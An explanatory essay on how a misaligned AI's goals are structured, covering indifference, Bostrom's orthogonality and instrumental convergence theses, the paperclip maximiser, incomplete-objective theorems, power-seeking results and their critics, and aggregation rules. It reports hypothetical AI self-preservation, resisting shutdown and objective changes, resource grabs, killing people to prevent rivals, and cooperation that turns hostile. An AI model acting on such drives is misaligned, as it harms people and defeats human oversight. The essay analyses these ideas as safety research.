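# How the goals of a misaligned AI are structured, and whether it would disregard human values

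## What it means for an AI to be indifferent to people

An artificial intelligence is indifferent to people when nothing it pursues for its own sake depends on how people fare. An indifferent AI does not aim to hurt anyone, but it may still hurt many people, much as a developer who drains a pond kills frogs without having anything against them. Since the early 2000s, several writers on AI risk have argued that indifference, combined with enough power, would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They have mostly used the example of an AI with one simple goal, usually making paperclips. Humans have many goals and an AI might too, so it matters which steps of the argument require a single simple goal and which would hold for an AI with dozens of goals.

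### Goals, optimisers and misalignment

An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. A satellite navigator that compares routes and picks the fastest is a simple example. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the broader term "optimization process" for anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, including natural selection. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport. Most claims about what a powerful AI would do are likewise predictions about the outcome, not the steps the AI would take to reach it.

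A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, which an agent can use to rank outcomes and compare gambles. If the number is the count of paperclips in existence, the agent prefers eleven paperclips to ten. It also prefers a coin flip between thirty and none to a guaranteed ten, because the coin flip yields fifteen on average.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety", even though nobody had programmed it to do either. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why it would seek resources. The robot's final goal is to play good chess,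 but it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore forms instrumental goals of getting both, and breaking into computers and robbing banks are ways of doing so.

A *misaligned AI* has final goals that differ from those the people affected, or its makers, would want it to pursue. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) describes a hypothetical household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, fails to grasp what it means to the family, and serves it for dinner. Misalignment is broader than indifference. An AI that cared about people's physical comfort but nothing else in their lives would be misaligned, but not indifferent to them.

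Saying that an AI "wants" something or is "indifferent" to people does not imply that it has feelings. Here, an AI "wants" paperclips if it reliably picks the actions it expects to produce more of them.

### Hostility, indifference and two kinds of care

An AI's utility function can be written as U(x, h), where *h* is how well people fare and *x* is everything else the AI's goals might count, such as paperclips or digits of pi. Suppose people fare better while *x* stays fixed. If the AI is hostile, U goes down. If it cares for people as an end, U goes up. If it is indifferent, U stays the same, so the function depends only on *x* and can be written as U(x).

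The remaining attitude is care for people as a means, which is easy to mistake for care for them as an end. Here too *h* has no place of its own in the utility function. But *x* depends on *h*, because people mine the metal or repair the computers, so the AI gets more *x* when they are healthy and cooperative. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He allowed that its makers might make promoting human welfare its best way of getting more decimals. But if the AI later expected more decimals from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goals had not changed. Similarly, the number of horses fell steeply when cars replaced them, and many of those that remain are kept because some people like having horses.

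An AI that looks after people only because doing so serves its final goals is still indifferent to them. In other circumstances, it can act like a hostile AI. If people might switch it off or build a rival, it has an instrumental reason to get them out of the way. Bostrom notes in a footnote that human beings might be potential threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. Conduct over a short period is therefore weak evidence of an AI's attitude, since an indifferent AI can be as helpful as one that cares about people as an end while helping people serves its goals.

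Sarma and Hay dismissed outright hostility, the attitude of the film villain, as a distraction, because it presupposes a goal structure that someone has defined in opposition to human values. One reason to agree with them is that hostility, like care as an end, requires a final goal that refers to people. Indifference does not, so it is the default when someone chooses a goal, or some process produces one, without reference to people. Whether the processes that produce real AI systems leave people out in this way is an empirical question.

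### The sentence about atoms

The standard statement of indifference is Yudkowsky's (2006) line that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you ...". The line dates from the August 31, 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

People often quote the line with the paperclip story, and LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* uses it as an epigraph, but the original passage doesn't mention paperclips. Yudkowsky was discussing an AI that has molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and can therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its target, whatever that is. He wrote that this is fatal for us unless the AI chooses specifically by how the rearrangement affects people and other living things.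 His argument doesn't depend on how many goals the AI has, so a target with a hundred components would be as fatal as a target with one if none of the components involved people.

The passage assumes that the AI has enormous power. Yudkowsky sketched how it might get that power: a very fast AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and pays or tricks somebody to get them to mix the vials that arrive by courier. He offered this as one imaginable route and said he did not know the shortest one.

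A decade later he restated the point in economic terms, in a list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, asking which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) published the list with his replies, in which he granted that AIs are not "automatically nice". In the economic version, which includes paperclips, people are in danger because leaving them alive has an opportunity cost, meaning whatever the AI could have made with the same resources. This version is better because talk of atoms can suggest that an AI would kill people to use their bodies. An AI that took the farmland or blocked the sunlight would kill people even if it had no use for their bodies.

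### Bostrom's two theses

The sentence about atoms rests on two general claims, which Bostrom gave their usual names and wording in 2012. One is the *orthogonality thesis*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." He added that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal".

By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He did not mean wisdom, or rationality in some richer sense. To mark the difference he borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who will therefore accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on a Wednesday. Perhaps that is irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. (Some philosophers think that a superintelligence,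 an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, would correct such goals in itself. That is a separate dispute.)

The "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a system that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. It holds that an intelligent AI that cares deeply about people is as possible as one that counts grains of sand, though Bostrom thought the sand-counter would be easier to build.

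The *instrumental convergence thesis* concerns what agents with very different final goals would have in common. Bostrom held that several instrumental values are convergent. He meant by this that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list has five entries:

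- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- the acquisition of resources

Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drives" for instrumental goals because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is useful to people with many different aims, yet nobody has a drive to do it.

The argument about indifference rests mainly on the fifth entry, resource acquisition. Bostrom reasoned that an agent with mature technology could use matter and energy to further almost any goal, for example by building more computers, more backups or stronger defences. He added that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily gather or use resources, or for one that faces rivals as strong as itself. Critics have since raised more fundamental objections to the thesis.

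Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable AI could be indifferent to people. The convergence thesis gives a reason to expect such an AI to want what people are using. Together, the two theses still don't establish how likely anyone is to build one.

### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example, which joins the two theses, is older than either of their names. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) listed ways in which artificial minds might differ from human ones, and remarked that a superintelligence could have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, he imagined a well-meaning team making a serious mistake in designing the goal system, with the result that the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

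The paperclip example shows that pursuing a goal can be lethal even if the goal isn't sinister and doesn't mention people. It was not offered as a forecast. According to the LessWrong Wiki, paperclips make a good example because no one is likely to build an AI with that goal, and because the goal carries no emotional charge to distract the reader. Other goals would work as well. An AI whose only aim was to eliminate cancer could succeed by killing everyone who might get it, and one trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn all the matter it could reach into computers. The example therefore holds even if no company would ever ask for infinite paperclips.

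The paperclip example is simplified in a second way, which does affect the argument. A paperclip maximiser has only one final goal, with no upper limit, so it treats any matter that is neither a paperclip nor helping to make one as waste. The orthogonality thesis allows for this very particular kind of agent, but it equally allows for agents with thirty goals, some of them modest.

### The argument in four premises

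Without the paperclips, the argument for catastrophe by indifference has four premises:

1. The AI's final goals give no weight to how people fare.
2. The AI can meet those goals better with more resources.
3. The AI is able to take the resources that people need.
4. Nothing else gives the AI a reason to hold back.

The conclusion is that people lose what they need to live. The argument needs all four premises, and none of them involves malice. Yudkowsky called the error of relying on the third alone the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but we can't infer from this whether it will.

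Premise 3 is about power, which depends little on how many goals the AI has and mainly on the available technology and the strength of whoever might resist. The other three premises all change in nature if the AI has many goals instead of one.

Premise 1 holds for an agent with a single objective if that objective gives no weight to people, but for an agent with many objectives it holds only if none of them do. An objective that does give weight to people may still not protect them, because it might concern them in a way they would hate, or carry so little weight that the other objectives override it whenever they conflict. People could therefore lose what they need even if premise 1 is false and this particular argument fails.

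Premise 2 is almost trivially true of the paperclip maximiser, which can always use more steel. An AI with many goals might fully meet some of them with few resources. Whether it would ever have enough depends on whether *all* its goals can be fully met with limited resources, and on how it combines them when it makes a choice.

As for premise 4, an agent with one goal that leaves people out can have only instrumental reasons not to harm them, either because they are useful to it or because they are dangerous to provoke. An agent with several goals could also spare people because one of its goals happens to protect them, even if that goal has nothing to do with human welfare. Keeping the Earth's ecosystems as they are is an example. But such a goal could equally well give the agent a reason to act against people, since people damage ecosystems.

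These differences matter only if an AI that starts out with many goals keeps them. If the goals merged into one over time, or one crowded out the rest, the paperclip maximiser would describe the AI's later behaviour better than its earlier behaviour. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would preserve its top goal, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved, but he limited this argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal. He observed that humans have a complicated mix of competing drives and ideals, and may have no top goal at all.

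## What optimisation does to a value the objective leaves out

An AI that gives no weight to people may still make them worse off, even though it has no reason to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a general explanation in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in Soares, 2015, *The Value Learning Problem*). If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

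When an objective leaves out a variable, resources tied up in that variable do nothing to advance the objective, so a good optimiser finds them and uses them for something that does.

### An example with twelve units of water

Suppose an AI divides twelve units of water a day between farms, factories and a river that supplies villages downstream. People value all three uses, but each further unit given to a use adds less value than the one before. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the amounts going to farms, factories and the river, the value to people is √a + √b + √c. The AI's makers have meters on the farms and factories but none on the river, so they give the AI the objective √a + √b.

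| Farms | Factories | River | AI's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the AI makes people better off by their own standard, because the farms and factories were short of water. The best division is four units each, but the AI keeps taking water from the river beyond that point. Its score keeps rising, so its makers can't tell from the score that anything is wrong. By the end people are worse off than before they switched the AI on. The last hundredth of a unit that the AI takes from the river adds about 0.002 to its score and lowers the value to people by 0.1, about fifty times as much. The AI takes it anyway, because its objective doesn't include that loss.

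Giving the AI more goals does not help the river unless one of them involves the river or something that depends on it. If the AI's makers add hospitals as a third measured use, valued in the same way as the others, the AI sends four units to each measured use and none to the river. With thirty measured uses, each gets 0.4 units and the river still gets none.

Russell's "often" allows for exceptions. If the farms needed workers from the villages, the AI would leave the villagers enough water to keep working, which is care for people as a means. The AI also gains nothing by changing a variable that uses no water, such as the colour of the pumps. The variables at risk are those that use something scarce the AI needs for its goals, or that change as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

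Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, compared the pattern to a theorem in linear programming. When an objective is linear and the limits on the available options are linear too, a best option lies at a corner of the space of options. Soares thought that optimal solutions tend towards corners and edges more generally, for intuitively similar reasons. His example was a 2001 proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to build an AI that produces as many signs of positive human emotion as possible. The objective counts human-shaped things that look happy, but it leaves out their size and their moral worth. The highest counts therefore come from vast numbers of tiny, cheap animatronic figures. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

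The makers could patch the goal, but each patch closes one route to a high count and leaves the AI looking for the next. If they insist on real humans, the AI might drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. MIRI's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the same problem with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. The broom scores one point for a full cauldron. Mickey's own preferences also include minus ten for a flooded workshop, minus a million if someone gets killed, a small bonus if the whole thing is funny, and many more terms that he would struggle to write down.

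People may not know which variables they have left out. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to design an oscillating circuit. Working on a physical circuit board, the algorithm turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had run in an abstract simulation containing every feature the designers thought relevant.

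### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a formal version of Russell's remark. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and a state of the world, *s*, is a list of the attributes' values. People's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents physical limits. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute brings the world closer to those limits. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

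A human gives a robot a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes (*J* < *L*). The proxy must be continuous and increase with each of its *J* attributes, but the human can otherwise combine them in any way. The robot then changes the world step by step, staying within the physical limits, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value or grows without bound.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the supposed final state was not the best one.

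A floor might be harmless, so this doesn't yet show that people lose much. The second theorem gives conditions under which they lose as much as you like. Pick any level of utility *u*, however terrible. The robot will end up at *u* or below, whichever J attributes the human chose, if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
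- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

The first condition is also necessary for the general guarantee. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise while repeatedly returning the world to an acceptable state.

Ordinary human values could satisfy the compactness condition. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility people gain from a little more of it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Compactness follows if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and that the constraint always rises at some minimum rate. Under these conditions, it is enough that *people* have diminishing returns in everything they value. A world with a great deal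 of two good things and almost none of a third is then a bad one, and an incomplete objective pushes towards such a world.

In the water example, the amount of water in the river can't fall below zero, so the damage can't exceed 4.90. If the villagers would die without the river, ln c would describe its value better than √c, and the value to people would fall without limit as the river dried up.

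Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100, so the best division gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The proxy is highest with about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and the system eventually did harm with each one.

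Since *J* can be any number below *L*, the result holds whether the proxy includes one attribute or all but one. It applies to an AI with ninety-nine of a hundred human values as well as to a paperclip maximiser. It holds even if the ninety-nine are well chosen, and however the AI weighs them against each other. Extra goals could still reduce the harm before the AI reaches the limit, or where the floors are high. But eventual ruin is still guaranteed as long as the proxy omits something with a low floor.

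The theorem depends on strong assumptions. In the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), one referee complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". Because C rises with every attribute, everything people value competes with everything else, so the theorem assumes a conflict between the AI's goals and people's needs. The proxy also rises with every attribute it includes, so the AI always gains from having more of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI whose goals could all be fully met with finite resources, or a world in which the missing value needs nothing that the AI can use.

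An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a large reward for reaching the real goal and a small one for reaching an instrumental goal. In its main example, an agent that collects the large reward must spend a very long time in an unrewarding state before it can try again, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the instrumental goal permanently. A designer could make the same mistake by adding goals to an AI to try to cover more of what people value.

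### Remedies inside the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy in which the robot holds every attribute missing from the proxy constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. This is difficult because the robot has to protect many things that nobody has listed. A referee also pointed out that if a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The remedy is therefore suitable only if nothing changes except through the robot.

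Another remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This does not protect against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a vast amount of some missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the human can react. The best guarantee against that robot is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. Regular updates work better if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces missing attributes only to increase the ones in the proxy. The human can then put the J attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, let the robot improve the world a little, and choose again. In the water example, the human would add the river to the objective once it began to run low.

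Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that each such step helps, as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can respond and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its objective. An AI with the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list would have a reason to interfere, because one of those goals is to keep its present goals. A harder objection to answer, also from the referees, is that the human must know the true utility function to know which attributes have the highest sensitivity, and could then simply give that function to the robot.

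Combining the two remedies works even better in theory. If the human repeatedly picks the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy, while the robot holds everything else constant, the world converges on the state that is best for people. But this result requires the assumptions behind both remedies to hold.

Optimising an incomplete objective often does good before it does harm, so stopping early could avoid the harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several works on limiting optimisation power for this purpose. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps improving after the world has begun to get worse.

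### Why an indifferent AI might use what people need

The theorem implies a danger to people only if the AI has a use for what they need. Space contains far more matter and energy than the Earth, so a powerful AI might leave people alone and mine asteroids instead.

An indifferent AI could take energy from both the sun and the biosphere. The biosphere holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. Even if the sun holds more, the AI would have reason to harvest the biosphere if extraction yielded more energy than it used. A small amount of energy early on might also be worth a lot, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that expanded sooner could reach more of them.

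The AI might also kill people without touching the Earth. If it surrounded the sun with machinery to collect its light, or took the sun apart, the Earth would freeze.

People could also create rivals to the AI. Having just built one superintelligence, they could build another with different goals, and the second might seriously threaten the first even if people themselves did not. Killing people could take fewer resources than preparing for whatever they might build next.

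Of these, the point about the sun seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the Earth's small stock of energy being worth taking. It does require engineering on an astronomical scale. The point about rivals requires much less technology, and it could apply to an AI that needs few resources for its own goals. But an AI that already controlled the world's computers might prevent rivals without killing anyone.

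All these reasons assume that the AI is completely indifferent to people. They explain why such an AI would kill people, but they aren't evidence that a real AI would be completely indifferent. An AI that cared slightly about people would need a separate analysis.

### Do more resources always help?

The theorem and the argument about the sun both assume that the AI keeps wanting more. The usual defence of that assumption is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of a closely related claim.

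They used *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state *s* as

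POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, V* is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from there, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well by many different goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

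Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. At a fork, for example, the right-hand branch might contain a copy of everything on the left, plus some further options. If a reward function makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards on the left with those of their copies on the right produces one that makes it best to go right. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, and the further options give additional reward functions a reason to favour the right. Being shut down often resembles a branch with a single dead end, while staying on leads to many states.

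"Most" can mean a large majority. Shuffling a given set of rewards between states produces different reward functions, and the original result was that in one toy environment, avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least half of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, dying immediately would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

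None of this requires an AI with a single simple goal. A reward function can combine thirty goals into one number per state. A typical reward function in these counts isn't simple, because the number it assigns to each state has little to do with the numbers for other states, so a simple goal like maximising paperclips is, if anything, unusual among them.

But these models contain no people, so they don't show that an agent that keeps its options open would take things people need. Turner and colleagues also proved their results for optimal policies, not the policies that real systems learn, and they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. A state's power also depends on which goals you average over. If you average only over goals that the dead end serves best, the dead end has the most power.

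### Critics of instrumental convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, argued that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that resources would be useful to an AI if it had them with the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to build advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

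Gallow tested the second claim by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. If Sia has *n* available acts, a bias towards resources would make her more than 1/n likely to choose the act that brings her resources. Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving her present desires and having more choices later. He found no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources, and concluded that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

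The bias towards more choices fits what Turner and colleagues proved, so the disagreement is mostly about what the bias implies. Gallow distinguishes having more choices from having more resources or power, though the two may overlap in a particular decision. A person who keeps an afternoon free has more choices later without being any richer.

One reply to Gallow is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the drawbacks would rarely deter it. He answered that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about Sia's desires. His answer is right about time and risk, which matter for some goals and not others. It helps much less with harm to people, which ought to matter most, because by definition that harm is not a drawback for an indifferent AI.

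Another worry is that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. Gallow assumed random desires for the sake of argument, but noted that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. We can therefore learn little about the goals that training produces by counting all possible goals. This limits his reassuring results as much as Turner and colleagues' worrying ones. Companies that train AIs on long, open-ended projects might give them goals for which resources are unusually useful.

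David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading power-seeking theorems, including those of Turner and colleagues, face five challenges as support for the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes a more basic complaint, that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers whether existing accounts, such as the view that promoting a goal means making it more likely to come about, can support the argument.

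In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He thought the claim might not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. A steelworks would probably give more power than a laboratory to an AI that makes paperclips, and less to one that cures diseases. But Tarsney also found that convergence predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could control both the steelworks and the laboratory wouldn't have to choose. This partly answers the sceptics, since the argument about indifference is about AIs with that kind of chance, but it leaves open whether any AI will have one.

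*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), like Gallow, separates what would help an agent reach a goal from what the agent will do. It adds that agents have multiple goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others. On this view, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that an AI would find the disempowerment of humanity "an acceptable sacrifice" for power. That is a fair demand to make of an argument about AIs in general, since each extra goal is one more that a grab for power could set back. But disempowering humanity is a sacrifice for an AI only if it would set back one of that AI's goals.

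## How several goals divide resources

Suppose an AI wants people to do well, so disempowering humanity would set back one of its goals. It also wants something we don't care about, such as paperclips, and it cares about paperclips a million times as much. Whether people get anything depends mainly on the AI's *aggregation rule*, the way it combines its goals into a choice, and much less on how many goals it has.

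### A weight of one in a million

Let the AI's total resources equal 1. It gives a share *h* to people and the remaining 1 − h to paperclips. The paperclip goal has a weight of 1, and the human goal has a weight *w* of one millionth.

Under a *linear weighted sum*, each goal's value is proportional to the resources it gets. The AI maximises wh + (1 − h), where h is the share of resources that goes to people and w is the weight on their goal. If w is one millionth, moving a unit of resources from paperclips to people adds a millionth of a point and subtracts a whole point, so people get nothing. They would still get nothing if w were 0.99. Even if the AI had a thousand goals, all linear in the same resources, it would give everything to the goal with the highest return per unit, and an observer could easily mistake it for an agent with a single objective.

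Diminishing returns change the result. If both goals have logarithmic returns, the AI maximises w ln h + ln(1 − h). It moves resources to people until a little more would add the same weighted value to either goal, which happens when w/h = 1/(1 − h). This gives h = w/(1 + w), or almost exactly one millionth. People can't end up with nothing because the human goal has logarithmic returns, and ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero. They would still get a millionth if only the paperclip goal were linear, but they would get nothing if only the human goal were linear.

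A millionth of the sun's output could be plenty for people. The Earth intercepts a little under half a billionth, so a millionth would be about 2,200 times what it receives now. But if returns follow a square-root curve, as in the water example, people get only about a trillionth, or roughly 1/450 of the sunlight the Earth now receives. An AI could give human welfare a positive weight, with diminishing returns, and still leave people with almost no sunlight.

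People's needs may also have a limit. Suppose one billionth of the resources, a share *c*, meets the human goal in full, and anything more adds nothing. Up to that limit, each unit given to people returns w/c, 1,000 times as much as a unit given to a linear paperclip goal. The AI therefore provides for people first and turns everything else into paperclips, giving up only a billionth of its paperclips.

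In general, the AI meets a limited human goal if w > c, where w is the goal's weight and c is the share of resources needed to meet it. If the weight were one ten-billionth and people still needed a billionth of the resources, each unit used on them would yield only a tenth as much value as one used on paperclips, so the AI would give them nothing. The condition doesn't become harder to satisfy as the AI gains resources. If its resources double, meeting people's needs is worth half as much relative to all the paperclips it could make, but also takes half as large a share of its resources.

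Under a *lexicographic* rule, or strict ranking, the AI compares options by its top goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, so the goals' weights don't matter. If people come first, they get the whole billionth and paperclips get the rest. People get nothing if paperclips come first, unless the paperclip goal also has a limit.

An AI could also maximise the score of whichever goal is worst served. If each goal's score is its share of resources, two goals would get half each and thirty-one would get one thirty-first each, so the number of goals does matter here. If people need only a billionth of resources, and their score is instead the fraction of their needs that the AI meets, they get practically all of that billionth.

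| Aggregation rule | What the AI maximises | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | wh + (1 − h) | Nothing |
| Sum of logarithms | w ln h + ln(1 − h) | About a millionth |
| Sum of square roots | w√h + √(1 − h) | About a trillionth |
| Sum with a limited human goal | w × (fraction of needs met) + (1 − h) | A billionth, which is all they need |
| Strict ranking, people first | Needs met, then paperclips | A billionth, which is all they need |
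| Strict ranking, paperclips first | Paperclips, then needs met | Nothing |
| Worst-served goal | The smaller of h and 1 − h | Half |

Under the worst-served rule, the AI would give people more if it cared less about them. If you multiply the human score by a millionth, it is the lower of the two scores almost whatever the AI does, so the AI gives people all but a millionth of the resources. *Chebyshev scalarisation*, a version of the rule that machine-learning researchers use, avoids this by weighting each goal's shortfall from its best possible score and minimising the largest weighted shortfall. People then get about a millionth of the resources, or 99.9 per cent of what they need if a billionth would satisfy them.

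All these results depend on how the AI measures each goal. It needs a common scale to judge whether paperclips and people are equally well served, and the goals themselves don't supply one. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, called this the exchange rate problem. His example is an objective that adds total human wellbeing to average wellbeing. A weighting that seems sensible for today's population could fail if technology allowed a far larger one, because the total would grow until the average no longer affected the choice. Eckersley found versions of the same problem in more elaborate rules, including *softmin*, a softer form of the worst-served rule that still responds a little to the other goals, and an imagined parliament in which ethical theories vote. He preferred objectives that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

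### What the arithmetic assumes

The example assumes that the human goal correctly describes what people need, keeps its weight, and doesn't interact with the paperclip goal. Each assumption could be false.

The AI stops providing for people once it has met its own representation of the goal. A goal that one well-kept village would satisfy takes fewer resources than a goal that requires eight billion people to thrive, so it passes the test w > c more easily, but it is much worse for nearly everyone. We need evidence, rather than arithmetic, to judge whether training would produce a goal about people at all, and in a form that they would welcome.

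Stability matters because the AI acts on whatever weights it has at the time. In the example, the weight is 1,000 times larger than it needs to be, but it would still drop below the threshold if it halved ten times. The AI would then go from giving people everything they need to giving them nothing. With logarithmic returns, people's share would instead shrink in step with the weight.

Interaction between the goals seems to me the assumption most likely to fail.

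The example counts only the resources people use, but the full loss includes everything the paperclip goal loses because people are there. If leaving people free carried a one in 100,000 chance that they would build a rival AI that takes everything, the expected loss would be one hundred-thousandth of all resources. That is ten times the weight of the human goal, so the AI would not leave them free. It might look for a way to meet the human goal that sacrifices fewer paperclips, such as keeping people comfortable but without computers. Sparing the Earth could also delay the AI. If it set back the AI's expansion by some fixed fraction, the loss in paperclips would grow with the number the AI could otherwise expect to make, while the value of meeting people's needs stayed the same.

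The example also leaves out risk. Under a weighted sum, an AI that gives people a weight of one millionth would provide for them when it was sure of the consequences. But it would also accept a 1 per cent chance of wiping them out in return for any gain larger than a hundred-millionth of its resources.

### Building the rules into a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for some actions and penalising it for others. The reward is normally a single number, but in *multi-objective reinforcement learning* it is a list of numbers, one for each goal. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all such policies. The front usually contains many policies, so someone still has to choose an aggregation rule to pick one.

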